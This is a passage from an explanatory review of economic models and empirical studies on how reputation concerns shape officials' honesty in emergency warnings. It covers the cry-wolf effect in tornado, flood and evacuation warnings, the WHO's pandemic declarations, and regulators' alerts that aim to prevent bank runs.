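Suppose the adviser's information is right 80 per cent of the time. A good adviser reports it honestly, a biased one always says "severe", and people think each type is equally likely. If the adviser warns of a severe threat and is right, the probability that the adviser is good falls from 1/2 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44, because a good adviser would miss some severe threats. If the warning is false, the probability falls to about 0.17. If the adviser says "mild", it rises to 1, even if the threat turns out to be severe.

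A good adviser who cares enough about being believed later will therefore sometimes say "mild" despite evidence of a severe threat. Listeners who expect this learn less from the reassurance. Morris proves that if the adviser's concern for reputation is strong enough, the messages convey no information. By this logic, a health agency that people suspect of liking restrictions for their own sake might keep quiet about a moderately worrying outbreak to save its credibility for a worse one. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from the lost information.

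### Imitating an agency that exaggerates a little

People may also think that an agency is fairly honest but not completely honest. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a health agency that may be either "behavioural" or opportunistic. A behavioural agency warns of every severe threat and also raises false alarms in a fixed share of mild emergencies. That share is small enough for people to trust the agency (less than half in the running example). An opportunistic agency wants people to take precautions in every emergency. After each emergency, everyone learns whether the threat was severe.

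In the equilibrium that is best for the opportunistic agency, its response to a mild threat depends on its reputation for being behavioural. If its reputation is very high, it always raises a false alarm, and people take precautions anyway. Admitting that the threat is mild would fully convince people that the agency is behavioural, but they already trust it so much that this would be worth less to the agency than the precautions it would lose now.

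At intermediate levels of reputation, the agency sometimes raises a false alarm and sometimes tells the truth. Suppose its reputation is 1/2, a behavioural agency would raise false alarms in a tenth of mild emergencies, and an opportunistic one would do so in half. An exposed false alarm lowers the reputation to 1/6, while truthfully reporting a mild emergency raises it to about 0.64. The opportunistic agency values this difference in future trust exactly as much as the extra precautions people take when it lies, so it is willing either to lie or to tell the truth. People strictly prefer to follow its advice.

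When the agency's reputation is low, it has less to lose, so the loss of reputation alone no longer offsets the gain from a false alarm. The agency raises as many false alarms as people will tolerate, which leaves them indifferent between obeying and ignoring an alarm. To keep it from raising even more, people must also punish exposed false alarms beyond the loss of reputation itself, perhaps by ignoring the agency for a while. In Best and Quigley's model, this kind of harmful penalty wipes out the benefit of lying at random.

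A patient agency can avoid most of that loss if people are unsure of its type. Mathevet and colleagues find that, as patience increases, an opportunistic agency's rate of false alarms approaches the best rate under commitment. In the running example, that means a false alarm in half of mild emergencies. This holds at all but extreme reputations, even if a behavioural agency would lie much less often. If a behavioural agency's own rate is just under one half, a patient enough opportunist can get an average payoff of nearly 2/3, the same as under full commitment, instead of the 1/3 it gets when people know its type. The results about behaviour assume that a better reputation is always worth more and that patient agencies lie more often when their reputations are better. The first assumption held in every case that Mathevet and colleagues computed, and the second held for patient agencies in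 almost all of them.

However, an opportunistic agency with a given degree of patience can do badly by imitating a type that exaggerates almost as much as people will tolerate. It then behaves so much like that type that one false alarm barely affects its reputation, so the risk of losing its reputation does not deter it from raising false alarms. Unless its reputation is extremely high, its payoff is then at most 1/3. Its reputation also tends to fall over time, because it raises false alarms more often than the type it imitates. People eventually become almost certain that the agency is opportunistic, but for a patient agency this happens so late that it hardly affects the total payoff.

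### Judging an official by messages alone

If people never learn whether past threats were severe, they cannot tell whether an agency that warns in a third of emergencies is warning about the severe ones or choosing at random. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) examines when a record of messages alone can support a reputation for following a particular reporting rule.

Their condition requires the official to strictly prefer the intended rule to every other rule that sends each message just as often. The official in the running example does not meet this condition because, as with Jain's quotas, he or she has no reason to prefer warning about severe threats.

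A slight dislike of lying can solve this problem. Suppose an official facing one severe threat and one mild threat will issue one warning. Warning about the severe threat requires no lies, while warning about the mild one instead requires calling the mild threat severe and the severe threat mild. The public sees one warning either way, but an official who dislikes lying prefers to warn about the severe threat. People who see the expected number of warnings can therefore infer that the official warns about severe threats first.

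An official can follow a rule that involves lying and still tell as few lies as possible for the number of warnings given, for example by warning in every severe emergency and in just under half of the mild ones. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient official who is slightly averse to lying can get almost the full benefit of such a rule if people think the official might be committed to it. People must also either be able to distinguish an official committed to this rule from one committed to another rule that produces warnings just as often, such as warning at random, or consider the other kind of official unlikely enough.

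More generally, the condition holds when larger lies are suitably worse for the official and the rule is monotone, meaning a more severe threat never leads to a weaker message. A rule fails the condition if it has the official sometimes call severe threats mild and mild threats severe, because the official could swap some of the messages and tell fewer lies without changing the record. Reputation also fails if the official prefers to use warnings on mild threats and people think it very unlikely that the official is committed to a better rule.

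A similar lying cost also overcomes Morris's problem. Luo and Wolitzky note that if Morris's game is repeated forever and people also think the adviser might be committed to the best reporting rule, a patient adviser can secure the benefits of that rule.

### Keeping promises

Officials also announce what they themselves will do, such as sending water tankers tonight or lifting a curfew on Sunday. People can check these promises more easily than claims about the severity of a threat. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies reputations for keeping such promises. In its model, an honest type chooses announcements strategically but always carries them out if it can, while an opportunistic type may break its word. People hear the current promise and know which past promises were kept, but not what those promises were.

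A reputation for keeping one's word can be more useful than a reputation for always doing the same thing. In an example from *A Reputation for Honesty*, a trusted firm's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and high-quality work earns it 1 when they are low and −1 when they are high. The firm averages 0 if it always delivers high quality. It averages 1/2 if it promises high quality only when costs are low and always keeps that promise, because customers stay away when costs are high and the firm then earns 0.

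Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a patient player of either type can get nearly the best payoff available with commitment in every equilibrium. First, any of the possible actions may sometimes be the only feasible one. An honest player may then have to announce any of them, so no promise proves that the player is dishonest. Second, when making a promise, the player usually knows which actions are feasible. This matters because a promise that becomes impossible to keep looks the same on the record as one broken by choice. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at its new foreign businesses made the bonuses hard to pay. Similarly, an agency that promises tankers before it knows whether the roads are open risks looking dishonest if the tankers cannot get through.

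Some people may doubt that any official would stay honest under every temptation. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2019) models sellers who all gain by betraying their customers and differ only in how much they gain. A patient seller can still do nearly as well as one who could fully commit in advance, provided customers think the seller might have very little to gain from betrayal. In the equilibria that are best for sellers, those with more to gain repeatedly use up their reputation and rebuild it. Even the least tempted sellers must sometimes be willing to betray customers, because otherwise the others could not pass for them.

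### When a real emergency looks like a pretext

A government that handles an emergency well may leave no proof that the emergency was real. Acharya, Grillo and Pei (2021), in *Building Trust in Government*, show that in such cases honest emergency measures can reduce trust in the government. After the bank bailouts of 2008, for example, many Americans wondered whether the money had prevented a deep recession or had been a favour to Wall Street.

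In each period of the model, a citizen decides whether to trust the government with an investment that it can tax. The government then sets low or high taxes. In normal times, citizens want low taxes and the government wants high ones. In a crisis, both want high taxes because the government needs the money to prevent a disaster. Only the government knows whether there is a crisis.

The model uses five quantities:

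- p is the probability of a crisis.
- τ is what the government gets from low taxes in normal times.
- c is what the investment costs the citizen.
- k is the government's loss in a crisis if it lacks the money to act.
- l is the citizen's loss in that case.

With τ = 0.5, k = 1, c = 0.25 and l = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Normal times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen does not invest | government 0, citizen 0 | government −1, citizen −0.5 |
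| Citizen invests, taxes are low | government 0.5, citizen 0.25 | government −1, citizen −0.75 |
| Citizen invests, taxes are high | government 1, citizen −0.25 | government 0, citizen −0.25 |

A citizen who pays high taxes ends up with a payoff of −0.25 whether the government averted a disaster or invented a reason to take the money. Neither that citizen nor anyone later can tell which happened, because people learn the truth about a crisis only if it goes badly.

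Acharya and colleagues assume that pl < c < (1 − p)(1 − τ). Citizens then invest if they expect high taxes only in crises, but not if they always expect them. If everyone could observe crises, a patient enough government could keep their trust permanently by taxing heavily only when necessary.

When citizens cannot observe crises, they have to respond to all high taxes with some loss of trust. Otherwise the government would tax heavily in normal times and claim that there had been a crisis. The penalty must cost the government at least 1 − τ, which is what it gains by overtaxing in normal times. An honest government pays this penalty after every real crisis, so its average payoff is at most

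(1 − p)τ − p(1 − τ) = τ − p

If citizens trust such a government in a share I of periods, its payoff is also

I × (1 − p)τ − (1 − I) × pk

Setting the two equal gives Acharya and colleagues' formula for the maximal frequency of trust:

I = (τ − p + pk) / ((1 − p)τ + pk)

If crises have probability 0.2, this is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and if they have probability 0.4, it is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The government must also be patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. More frequent crises reduce trust even though the government never abuses its power, because it has to use high taxes more often.

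More severe crises have the opposite effect. When the probability of a crisis is 0.2, increasing k from 1 to 2 raises the maximal frequency of trust from 0.83 to about 0.88. The government suffers more from facing a severe crisis without public support, so a shorter loss of trust is enough to deter abuse. The formulas of Acharya and colleagues imply that a higher k also raises social welfare, although they write that it lowers it. The government's best payoff stays at τ − p, and citizens gain from the additional trust.

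The analysis so far assumes that citizens know the government is strategic. Acharya and colleagues add a small chance that it is an honest type that sets high taxes only in crises. In this version, high taxes damage the government's reputation and low taxes improve it. The table compares the shares of periods in which citizens can trust a very patient government. The figures in the last row follow from their formulas. Some equilibrium reaches these levels, but they have not been proven to be maximums.

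| | Crisis probability 0.2 | Crisis probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can observe crises | 1 | 1 |
| They cannot, and know the government is strategic | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| They cannot, but it may be honest | 0.94 | 0.93 |

This additional trust does not necessarily benefit citizens. With a crisis probability of 0.2, a strategic government's average payoff rises from 0.30 to about 0.52, because it can sometimes overtax in normal times without losing too much of its reputation. The average citizen's payoff under such a government falls from about 0.11 to −0.02. Total welfare rises because the government gains more than citizens lose.

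In this model, the government sets taxes without announcing whether there is a crisis, and citizens judge it by those taxes. Letting it announce a crisis would not solve the problem, since a government that overtaxed in normal times would also announce one. The model therefore applies most directly to emergency taxes, curfews and other measures that authorities can impose. It applies to warnings only where a successful response also removes the evidence that the warning was true.

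## False alarms, missed disasters and a reputation for accuracy

An official may give a false warning because the evidence was wrong, without lying. People who think forecasters are honest but inaccurate have as much reason to ignore them as people who think forecasters lie. Researchers call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. The boy in the fable lied, but most research on the effect concerns honest mistakes.

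### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Suppose an exaggerating agency in the running example has perfect evidence but raises a false alarm in a quarter of mild emergencies. An honest agency always reports what its instruments show, but the instruments wrongly show a quarter of mild emergencies as severe. In twelve typical emergencies, each agency raises six alarms, two of them false. Someone who sees only the warnings and what followed cannot tell the two agencies apart, and should trust their alarms equally. But better instruments would reduce false alarms only from the honest agency. A penalty for false alarms would restrain the exaggerating agency, but it might make the honest one afraid to warn.

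Missed disasters can help distinguish faulty instruments from exaggeration, because faulty instruments usually fail to detect some severe threats, while an agency that only exaggerates misses none. But an honest agency may also warn on weak evidence because a missed disaster would be far worse than a false alarm. It will then have many false alarms and few misses, just like an exaggerator. To tell the two agencies apart, investigators have to find out what the agency knew when it gave the warning.

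*But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012), a paper on the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, compares the two problems to noise and distortion in a communication channel. A listener can recover a signal masked by noise if it repeats often enough, but repetition does not help with distortion, which changes the content systematically. Before the earthquake, the spokesperson for an official risk commission told the public that there was nothing to worry about and gave a false reason. The paper argues that the scientists on the commission could have corrected this at once. In the models, people can undo a distortion if they know its size, like the sceptics who subtract 20 points from every announcement, but the residents of L'Aquila had no way of knowing how large the distortion was.

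Public records can also make a speaker look more honest than he or she is. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model an online seller whose trust score rises with each honest admission of a fault and falls only when a buyer detects a false description. If the seller lies about a share u of faulty goods and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles at

(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

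A seller who lies half the time and gets caught half the time therefore ends up with an honesty score of 2/3 instead of the true 1/2. The seller profits from managing the score only if buyers take it at face value. An emergency agency's record can overstate its honesty in the same way, but it can also understate it, because an honest mistake can be recorded as a lie.

### Distorting warnings to look accurate

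Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, model an agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), that receives private early information about a series of threats and warns others to get them to act. They define the agency's reputation as how accurate others believe its information is. The model is a dynamic version of Bayesian persuasion, so people understand the agency's rule for deciding what to report, and they revise that belief by comparing its warnings with what happens. De Véricourt, in *Warning against a pandemic*, adds that the WHO cannot enforce the actions it requests, and that each country looks after its own population while the WHO's mission is to protect the world.

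Alizamir and colleagues find that an agency that wants a reputation for accuracy consistently reports its information accurately only when its reputation is moderate. When its reputation is low, it plays threats down, more so as its reputation improves. When its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates threats, more so as its reputation gets worse.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. There are two emergencies, each with the prior of 1/3 and threshold of 1/2 from the running example. The agency may be well informed, in which case its evidence is always right, or poorly informed, in which case its evidence points to a severe threat one time in three, whatever the truth. Nobody, including the agency, knows which it is, and its reputation is the probability that it is well informed. The agency wants people to act whenever its evidence points to a severe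 threat, and slightly prefers that they not act otherwise. If it reports honestly, people will act on its warnings as long as its reputation is at least 1/4.

| Reputation | What the agency does in the first emergency |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | withholds 25% of its warnings |
| 0.24 | withholds 84% of its warnings |
| 0.40 | reports its evidence honestly |
| 0.50 | also warns in 14% of cases that look mild |
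| 0.80 | also warns in 3% of cases that look mild |

If an agency with a reputation of 1/2 always reported its evidence, one false alarm would prove that it was poorly informed, and people would ignore it in the next emergency. Suppose instead that it also warns in one in seven of the cases where its evidence points to a mild threat. People know that it exaggerates, so a false alarm no longer proves that its evidence was wrong. In a mild emergency, a well-informed agency now warns with probability 1/7 and a poorly informed one with probability 3/7. A false alarm therefore lowers the agency's reputation only to 1/4, which is just enough for people to listen next time.

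This protection makes today's warnings less convincing. The chance that a threat is severe, given a warning, falls from 2/3 to 5/9, which is still high enough for people to act. An agency with a reputation of 4/5 can lose more trust before people stop listening, so it needs much less exaggeration to keep their attention after a false alarm.

With a reputation of 0.4, the agency would have to warn in a quarter of the cases that look mild to get the same protection. The chance of a severe threat after a warning would then be only 47 per cent, and people would ignore the warning. The agency would lose more today than it could expect to gain later, so it reports honestly.

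An agency with a reputation of 0.2 cannot get people to act today even if it is honest, so it can only try to earn their attention for the next emergency. A correct warning or a correct silence would raise its reputation above 1/4, and any mistake would destroy it. But its information is so poor that more than half of its warnings would be false. Withholding a quarter of them prevents more false alarms than it causes missed disasters, though it raises the chance that people will listen next time only slightly, from 64.4 to 65 per cent. The agency cannot withhold more, because a correct silence would then be too weak a sign of accuracy to bring its reputation up to 1/4. An agency with a reputation of 0.24 needs a smaller improvement, so it can withhold many more warnings.

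The example matches the published pattern only when the agency's reputation is above about 0.18. Below that, correctly staying silent once is not enough to make people listen, and the agency would do better to exaggerate. In the full model, the agency faces a longer series of threats and has more time to rebuild its reputation.

### What the WHO's record can show

The WHO appears to have erred in both directions. In an interview published as *COVID-19* (2020), Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang recalled that critics accused it of exaggerating when it declared an international emergency over the relatively mild H1N1 influenza of 2009, and of declaring one too late during the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014. The three also said that credibility may be the WHO's only resource, whereas the American CDC can deploy its own medical resources.

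The Ebola outbreak killed more than 10,000 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières declared it an emergency in March 2014, and the WHO did so in August. De Véricourt (2018) reports in *Death defying decisions* that the two organisations had nearly identical expertise and data. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the five-month gap.

The WHO may not have been protecting its reputation. According to de Véricourt, the charity looked closely at local conditions while the WHO compared the outbreak with past ones of similar size elsewhere, so the two may have read the data differently. The WHO may also have feared that a needless alarm would damage the region's economies. Critics have alleged that the pharmaceutical industry influenced its decision in 2009 and that China caused the WHO to delay its coronavirus declaration until 30 January 2020, but de Véricourt wrote soon afterwards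 that no definitive evidence of conflicts of interest had emerged. He thought it too early to say whether his model explained the coronavirus delay, and said only robust statistical studies could confirm or refute it.

Such a study would need a measure of the WHO's reputation before each decision. The model allows for exaggeration, honesty and playing down, so without that measure it could fit almost any record. Criticism over H1N1 may have moved the WHO's reputation into the range where it plays threats down, which would fit its delay over Ebola, but two episodes are too few to test this.

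### Why a distrusted agency might warn too often

Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher (2018), in *Optimal Credible Warnings*, conclude nearly the opposite about low credibility. In their model, a decision maker uses flood probabilities from hydrological forecasts to decide when to warn the population. People are uncertain how credible the warnings are, and change their beliefs after false alerts and missed floods. If credibility is low, the decision maker warns at lower probabilities of flooding, and so more often.

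Frequent warnings can produce more false alerts, which keep credibility low, and low credibility gives the decision maker a reason to keep warning too readily. Akakpo and colleagues compared real forecasting systems and found that forecasts containing unrealistic extreme scenarios could trap a community in this cycle.

The disagreement with Alizamir and colleagues may depend on what people give an agency credit for. In the two-emergency example, an agency with a reputation of 0.2 withholds warnings because a correct silence improves its reputation. Suppose instead that people take no notice when the agency is silent and nothing happens. Only a correct warning can then make them listen, so the agency needs to have warned if a severe threat arrives. Its best policy is to warn in all the cases that look severe and five-eighths of those that look mild. This raises the chance of a correct warning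 from 16 to 27 per cent, and one correct warning is still just enough to raise its reputation to 0.25.

People probably overlook most days when a flood agency gives no warning and no flood comes. They may pay more attention when a health agency plays down a widely reported outbreak and turns out to be right. If so, a distrusted agency would have a reason to warn too often about floods and too rarely about outbreaks already in the news.

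*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness and the efficiency* summarises a simulation of flood warnings in which trust also depends on the system's recent successes and failures. In the simulation, more false alarms led people to prepare less and suffer more damage. The best threshold for warning balanced false alarms against missed floods.

### An order that most people ignore

The cry-wolf effect can arise without anybody remembering past false alarms, provided people know what the authority wants. In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019), an authority receives a signal about whether a threat is real and decides whether to order an evacuation. The signal is right with probability τ. If the authority gives the order, each person decides whether to leave. People who leave a real threat still have a 1 per cent chance of coming to harm, so someone who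 would certainly be harmed by staying leaves if

probability of a real threat after an order ≥ cost of leaving / (0.99 × cost of harm)

In their numerical case, a threat is real one time in 2,000, and both sides value the harm to an evacuee at $1.5 million. Each departure costs the authority $100, and giving the order costs it another $20 per person. Rigos and colleagues set the evacuee's own cost of leaving at $200 and report partial compliance when τ is 0.8. Their formulas do not support this. Even with no information from the authority, leaving would spare a person expected harm worth about $742, so everybody would obey an order. If leaving costs the evacuee $1,500 instead, the same formulas do produce a cry-wolf effect:

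| Accuracy of the signal (τ) | How often the authority orders an evacuation | Chance that the threat is real after an order | Share of people who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36% | 0.10% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 0.10% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.45% | 100% |

Suppose that τ is 0.8 and the signal is reassuring. The chance of a real threat is then only about 1 in 8,000, but an evacuation would still spare each person an expected $186 of harm. If everybody obeyed, the authority would gain $86 per person after the cost of leaving, well above the $20 cost of the order, so it would order an evacuation whatever the signal. But people who lose $1,500 by leaving would not obey orders given regardless of the signal. In equilibrium, the authority orders an evacuation after every alarming signal and 28 per cent of reassuring ones, and only 23 per cent of people leave. At that rate of compliance, the expected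 gain from an order after a reassuring signal equals its cost.

When τ is 0.9, a reassuring signal is reliable enough that the authority no longer wants an evacuation after seeing one. People can then infer from an order that the signal was alarming, so everybody leaves. This is why Rigos and colleagues recommend spending on better detection. Making orders more expensive would have the same effect, but they regard it as wasteful. When τ is 0.8, a cost above $86 would stop the authority from ordering an evacuation after a reassuring signal. Rigos and colleagues expect no cry-wolf effect in some settings, such as a railway station, where leaving may cost a traveller less than an evacuation costs the authority.

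Rigos and colleagues also conclude that authorities should announce drills in advance, because people who cannot tell a drill from a real order will trust every order less. Their game contains no drills, but the numbers in the table allow a rough estimate of how many drills people would tolerate. With τ at 0.9, everyone would keep leaving until unannounced drills made up about 77 per cent of all orders. Beyond that, the chance of a real threat would be too small to justify losing $1,500. Unannounced drills can still help researchers observe how people behave.

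Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues, in *Optimal evacuation-decisions*, apply a similar approach to floods, combining a local government's decision to order an evacuation with people's decisions to comply.

*Public warnings in counterterrorism operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) examines the cry-wolf effect when the adversary acts strategically. Unlike a flood, a terrorist can respond to a warning by postponing the attack, which makes a true warning look false. If an agency gives twelve warnings, ten of them true, and the attackers call off half of the ten attacks, seven of the twelve warnings will seem mistaken. An attacker could also feed the agency false leads so that people tire of its warnings before the real attack. Apparent false alarms are therefore weaker evidence of inaccuracy in counterterrorism than in weather forecasting.

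### Do false alarms cost lives?

Tornadoes provide some of the best evidence, because the United States issues many warnings and records what follows. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Holding other factors constant, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, raised a tornado's expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

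The result held when Simmons and Sutter measured the false-alarm ratio over different areas and periods, but places with more false alarms may differ in some way that the analysis did not capture. The effect on casualties was about as large as the effect of earlier warnings. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

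A laboratory experiment can rule out differences between places. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington, in which 354 psychology students ran an imaginary company that salted roads against ice. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze carried a $5,000 penalty. Some students received advice on whether to salt, based on the probability of freezing.

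At these prices, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is at least one in five, so even the best possible advice will often be a false alarm. In the standard version, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64 per cent) were false alarms. Another version had nine more false alarms, or 38 out of 56 (68 per cent). Students who received the extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, were less likely to follow the advice and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate.

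A student who followed all the advice would have lost only $1,000 from the additional false alarms. The 45 recommendations cost $45,000 and avoided 16 penalties, a gain of $35,000. The 56 recommendations cost $56,000 and avoided 18 penalties, a gain of $34,000. The running example would predict no change in behaviour, because the advice was still well worth following on average, but students gradually became less willing to follow it. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. A stated probability also lets people see that a warning of a 30 per cent chance was not necessarily wrong just because nothing happened.

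The road-salting task is what forecasters call a cost-loss problem, in which someone can pay a small cost to avoid a larger loss. Bolton and Katok used a game of this type in a forecasting experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018). The title refers to a dilemma for forecasters, who will often be wrong if they always give firm warnings but may fail to persuade anyone to act if they hedge.

### Why some studies find no effect

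Simmons and Sutter noted that earlier researchers had found little evidence that false alarms reduced people's response to warnings, although intuition and theory suggested they should. LeClerc and Joslyn described their study as the first controlled experiment they knew of to find a significant effect of false alarms on weather decisions. People in some places seem to tolerate false alarms well. *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* gives the example of Hawaii, where people routinely receive tsunami warnings and respond properly, but it offers no figures.

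These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect is real but usually small. A survey after a single hurricane might easily miss it, whereas Simmons and Sutter had nineteen years of national data and LeClerc and Joslyn could control how many false alarms each student saw. People also have good reason to keep responding when precautions are easy and the danger is great. Someone who can escape a possible tsunami by walking uphill for an hour should be willing to do so even after many false alarms, but might refuse to close a business for a week after only two.

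How people interpret a false alarm probably also matters. If a hurricane turns away at the last moment, they can see that forecasters had a reason to warn them. They have less reason to forgive a false alarm if they suspect that officials knew the danger was small. Neither the tornado study nor the road-salting experiment involved deliberate exaggeration, so they can't show how much trust an agency would lose if people discovered that it had exaggerated on purpose.

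Mobile phone alerts could make the cry-wolf effect harder to reverse, because people can switch them off. Risques Infos, a French publication on risk, reported that the number of countries able to send emergency alerts to mobile phones rose from 2 in 2011 to 64 by February 2026, and asked what leads people to switch the alerts off. An agency may win back people who doubt its alerts by sending accurate ones, but only if they still receive them.

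### What people want from an alarm, and who dares to raise it

People who are annoyed by false alarms should be willing to pay for a warning system that produces fewer of them. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested this in the laboratory by offering participants signals about a harmful event whose probability they knew. Participants were willing to pay less for worse signals, but the difference was smaller than theory predicted. They did not fully allow for the higher cost of false alarms when the event was unlikely, or of missed events when it was likely.

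The distinction matters most for rare disasters. If one threat in ten is severe, a system that gets 10 per cent of mild cases and 10 per cent of severe cases wrong will, on average, give nine false alarms and miss one disaster in every hundred threats. Ugarov and colleagues found that their results fitted a rule of thumb in which people do not distinguish between the two error rates. Neither attitudes to risk nor poor skill with probabilities fully explained the pattern. People who think this way may accept a system that gives too many false alarms about rare events, even if they later stop responding to its alarms.

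The running example assumes that the official always wants more precautions, perhaps because a missed disaster would bring more blame than a false alarm. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that fear of blame can also keep people silent. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected others to see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if the disaster did not happen. American and Chinese samples showed the same reluctance, as did local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts.

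People who warn of rare risks have reason to fear looking wrong. A warning about a disaster with a 5 per cent chance of happening will seem wrong 19 times out of 20, even if the estimate is exactly right and the precautions are worth taking. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one to do so and when the risk was speculative.

*Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who knows his own competence, cares about his reputation and chooses when to predict a future event. Any prediction lowers his reputation at first, and later predictions lower it more. While he stays silent, his reputation slowly improves, even though everybody understands his incentives. Early predictions are also more credible and more informative, so an expert who waits to be surer of a threat may find that people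 take the eventual warning less seriously.

Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously, which would remove the fear of personal blame. But people can't check an anonymous expert's record, and the models of reputation depend on people knowing who was right before. A standing panel could avoid this problem by publishing its collective forecasts and their accuracy while keeping its members' votes secret.

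## Panic, bank runs and hoarding

Officials usually worry that people will ignore a true warning, but in some emergencies acting on the warning could cause the disaster. If depositors learn that their bank is short of cash, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and a bank that could have survived then fails. Officials have their best argument for deception in these situations, because falsely telling depositors that the bank will survive can persuade them to leave their money in, which can keep the bank from failing.

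### Two depositors and a fragile bank

Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, begin with a two-player game that can describe a bank with two depositors. Whatever the depositors do, a sound bank survives and a doomed bank fails. A fragile bank survives only if both leave their money in. A depositor who withdraws gets 1. One who stays gets 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails.

If both depositors know that the bank is fragile, the payoffs are:

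| | Second depositor stays | Second depositor withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| First depositor stays | 2 each | first 0, second 1 |
| First depositor withdraws | first 1, second 0 | 1 each |

This game has two equilibria. If each depositor expects the other to stay, staying pays 2 instead of 1, so both stay. If each expects the other to withdraw, staying pays nothing, so both withdraw and the bank fails. Both act sensibly in either case. Economists call this a coordination game because each person's best choice depends on what others do.

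Now suppose the depositors do not know the bank's condition and think it is sound with probability 0.6, fragile with probability 0.35 and doomed with probability 0.05. Staying pays at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average even if the other depositor withdraws, so both stay. If a regulator discovers the bank is fragile and says so, a run becomes possible. If the regulator falsely says the bank is sound and the depositors believe it, both stay and the bank survives. The lie then goes unexposed because the bank does not fail, whereas in most emergencies the damage reveals that a reassurance was false.

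The regulator could get the same result without lying by announcing only whether the bank is doomed. Depositors who hear that it isn't will put the probability that it is sound at 0.6/0.95, or 63 per cent, and leave their money in. By Sobel's definition this still deceives people about fragile banks, because the regulator could have told them more, but it works even when everybody understands it.

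Telling depositors only that a bank is not doomed stops working when fragile banks outnumber sound ones, as they might in a crisis. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for sound, 0.7 for fragile and 0.1 for doomed. A depositor who hears that the bank is not doomed then gives it only a 22 per cent chance of being sound, so a run is possible again. The regulator could call all the sound banks and just under two-sevenths of the fragile ones "sound", and a bank with that label would still have a better than even chance of being sound. The remaining fragile banks would still be open to runs. Basak and Zhou describe work by Li, Song and Zhao in which the best policy tells some people a bank's true strength and gives others a slightly higher figure. If depositors run whenever a run is an equilibrium, even that policy can't save every bank that could survive.

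### An alert worth waiting for

Basak and Zhou's general model is a regime-change game in which many people decide when, if ever, to "attack" a bank or a government's finances by withdrawing their money. Weak fundamentals can cause a disaster even if nobody attacks, whereas a panic is an attack that brings down a bank or a government's finances that would otherwise have survived. The authority in the model wants to prevent panics and assumes that people will behave in the worst way consistent with rationality.

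The authority promises to issue an alert at a fixed time, soon after the game begins, if and only if disaster has become inevitable. It never says anything false. In the two-depositor game, the alert comes between the depositors' first and second chances to withdraw. The authority issues it if the bank is doomed, or if the bank is fragile and someone has already withdrawn. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and withdrawing late from a bank that fails pays 0.9 instead of 1.

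A depositor should either withdraw at once or wait and withdraw only if the alert sounds. Anyone who plans to withdraw with or without an alert should do so at once to avoid the cost of delay. Anyone who has waited and hears the alert should withdraw, because the bank is then certain to fail.

Withdrawing at once pays 1. Waiting pays 2 if the bank is sound and at least 0.9 otherwise. Even a depositor who is sure that the other will run therefore expects at least

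0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12

from waiting, so both depositors wait. If the bank is fragile, nobody has withdrawn when the time for the alert comes, so no alert sounds and both stay. Only doomed banks fail.

When both depositors wait and hear no alert, they learn from the silence only that the bank is not doomed. That information was not enough to stop a run when the regulator announced it at the start. Waiting makes the difference because anyone who planned to run regardless would have run already. Those who remain therefore intend to stay unless they hear an alert.

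The alert must also account for earlier withdrawals. If the regulator promised to report only whether the bank had been doomed from the start, a depositor who waited while the other ran from a fragile bank would hear no alert and lose everything. Waiting would pay only 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.49 if the other depositor ran, so both might run at once.

### What the alert requires

The alert works only if people lose little by waiting. In the example, the cost of withdrawing late must be below 0.25. Basak and Zhou argue that a short wait costs little if a government's debt falls due on a fixed date, if a bank becomes vulnerable only when an expected shock arrives, or if investors need time to move their money. If a bank is already vulnerable and could collapse within minutes, even a very early alert may come too late.

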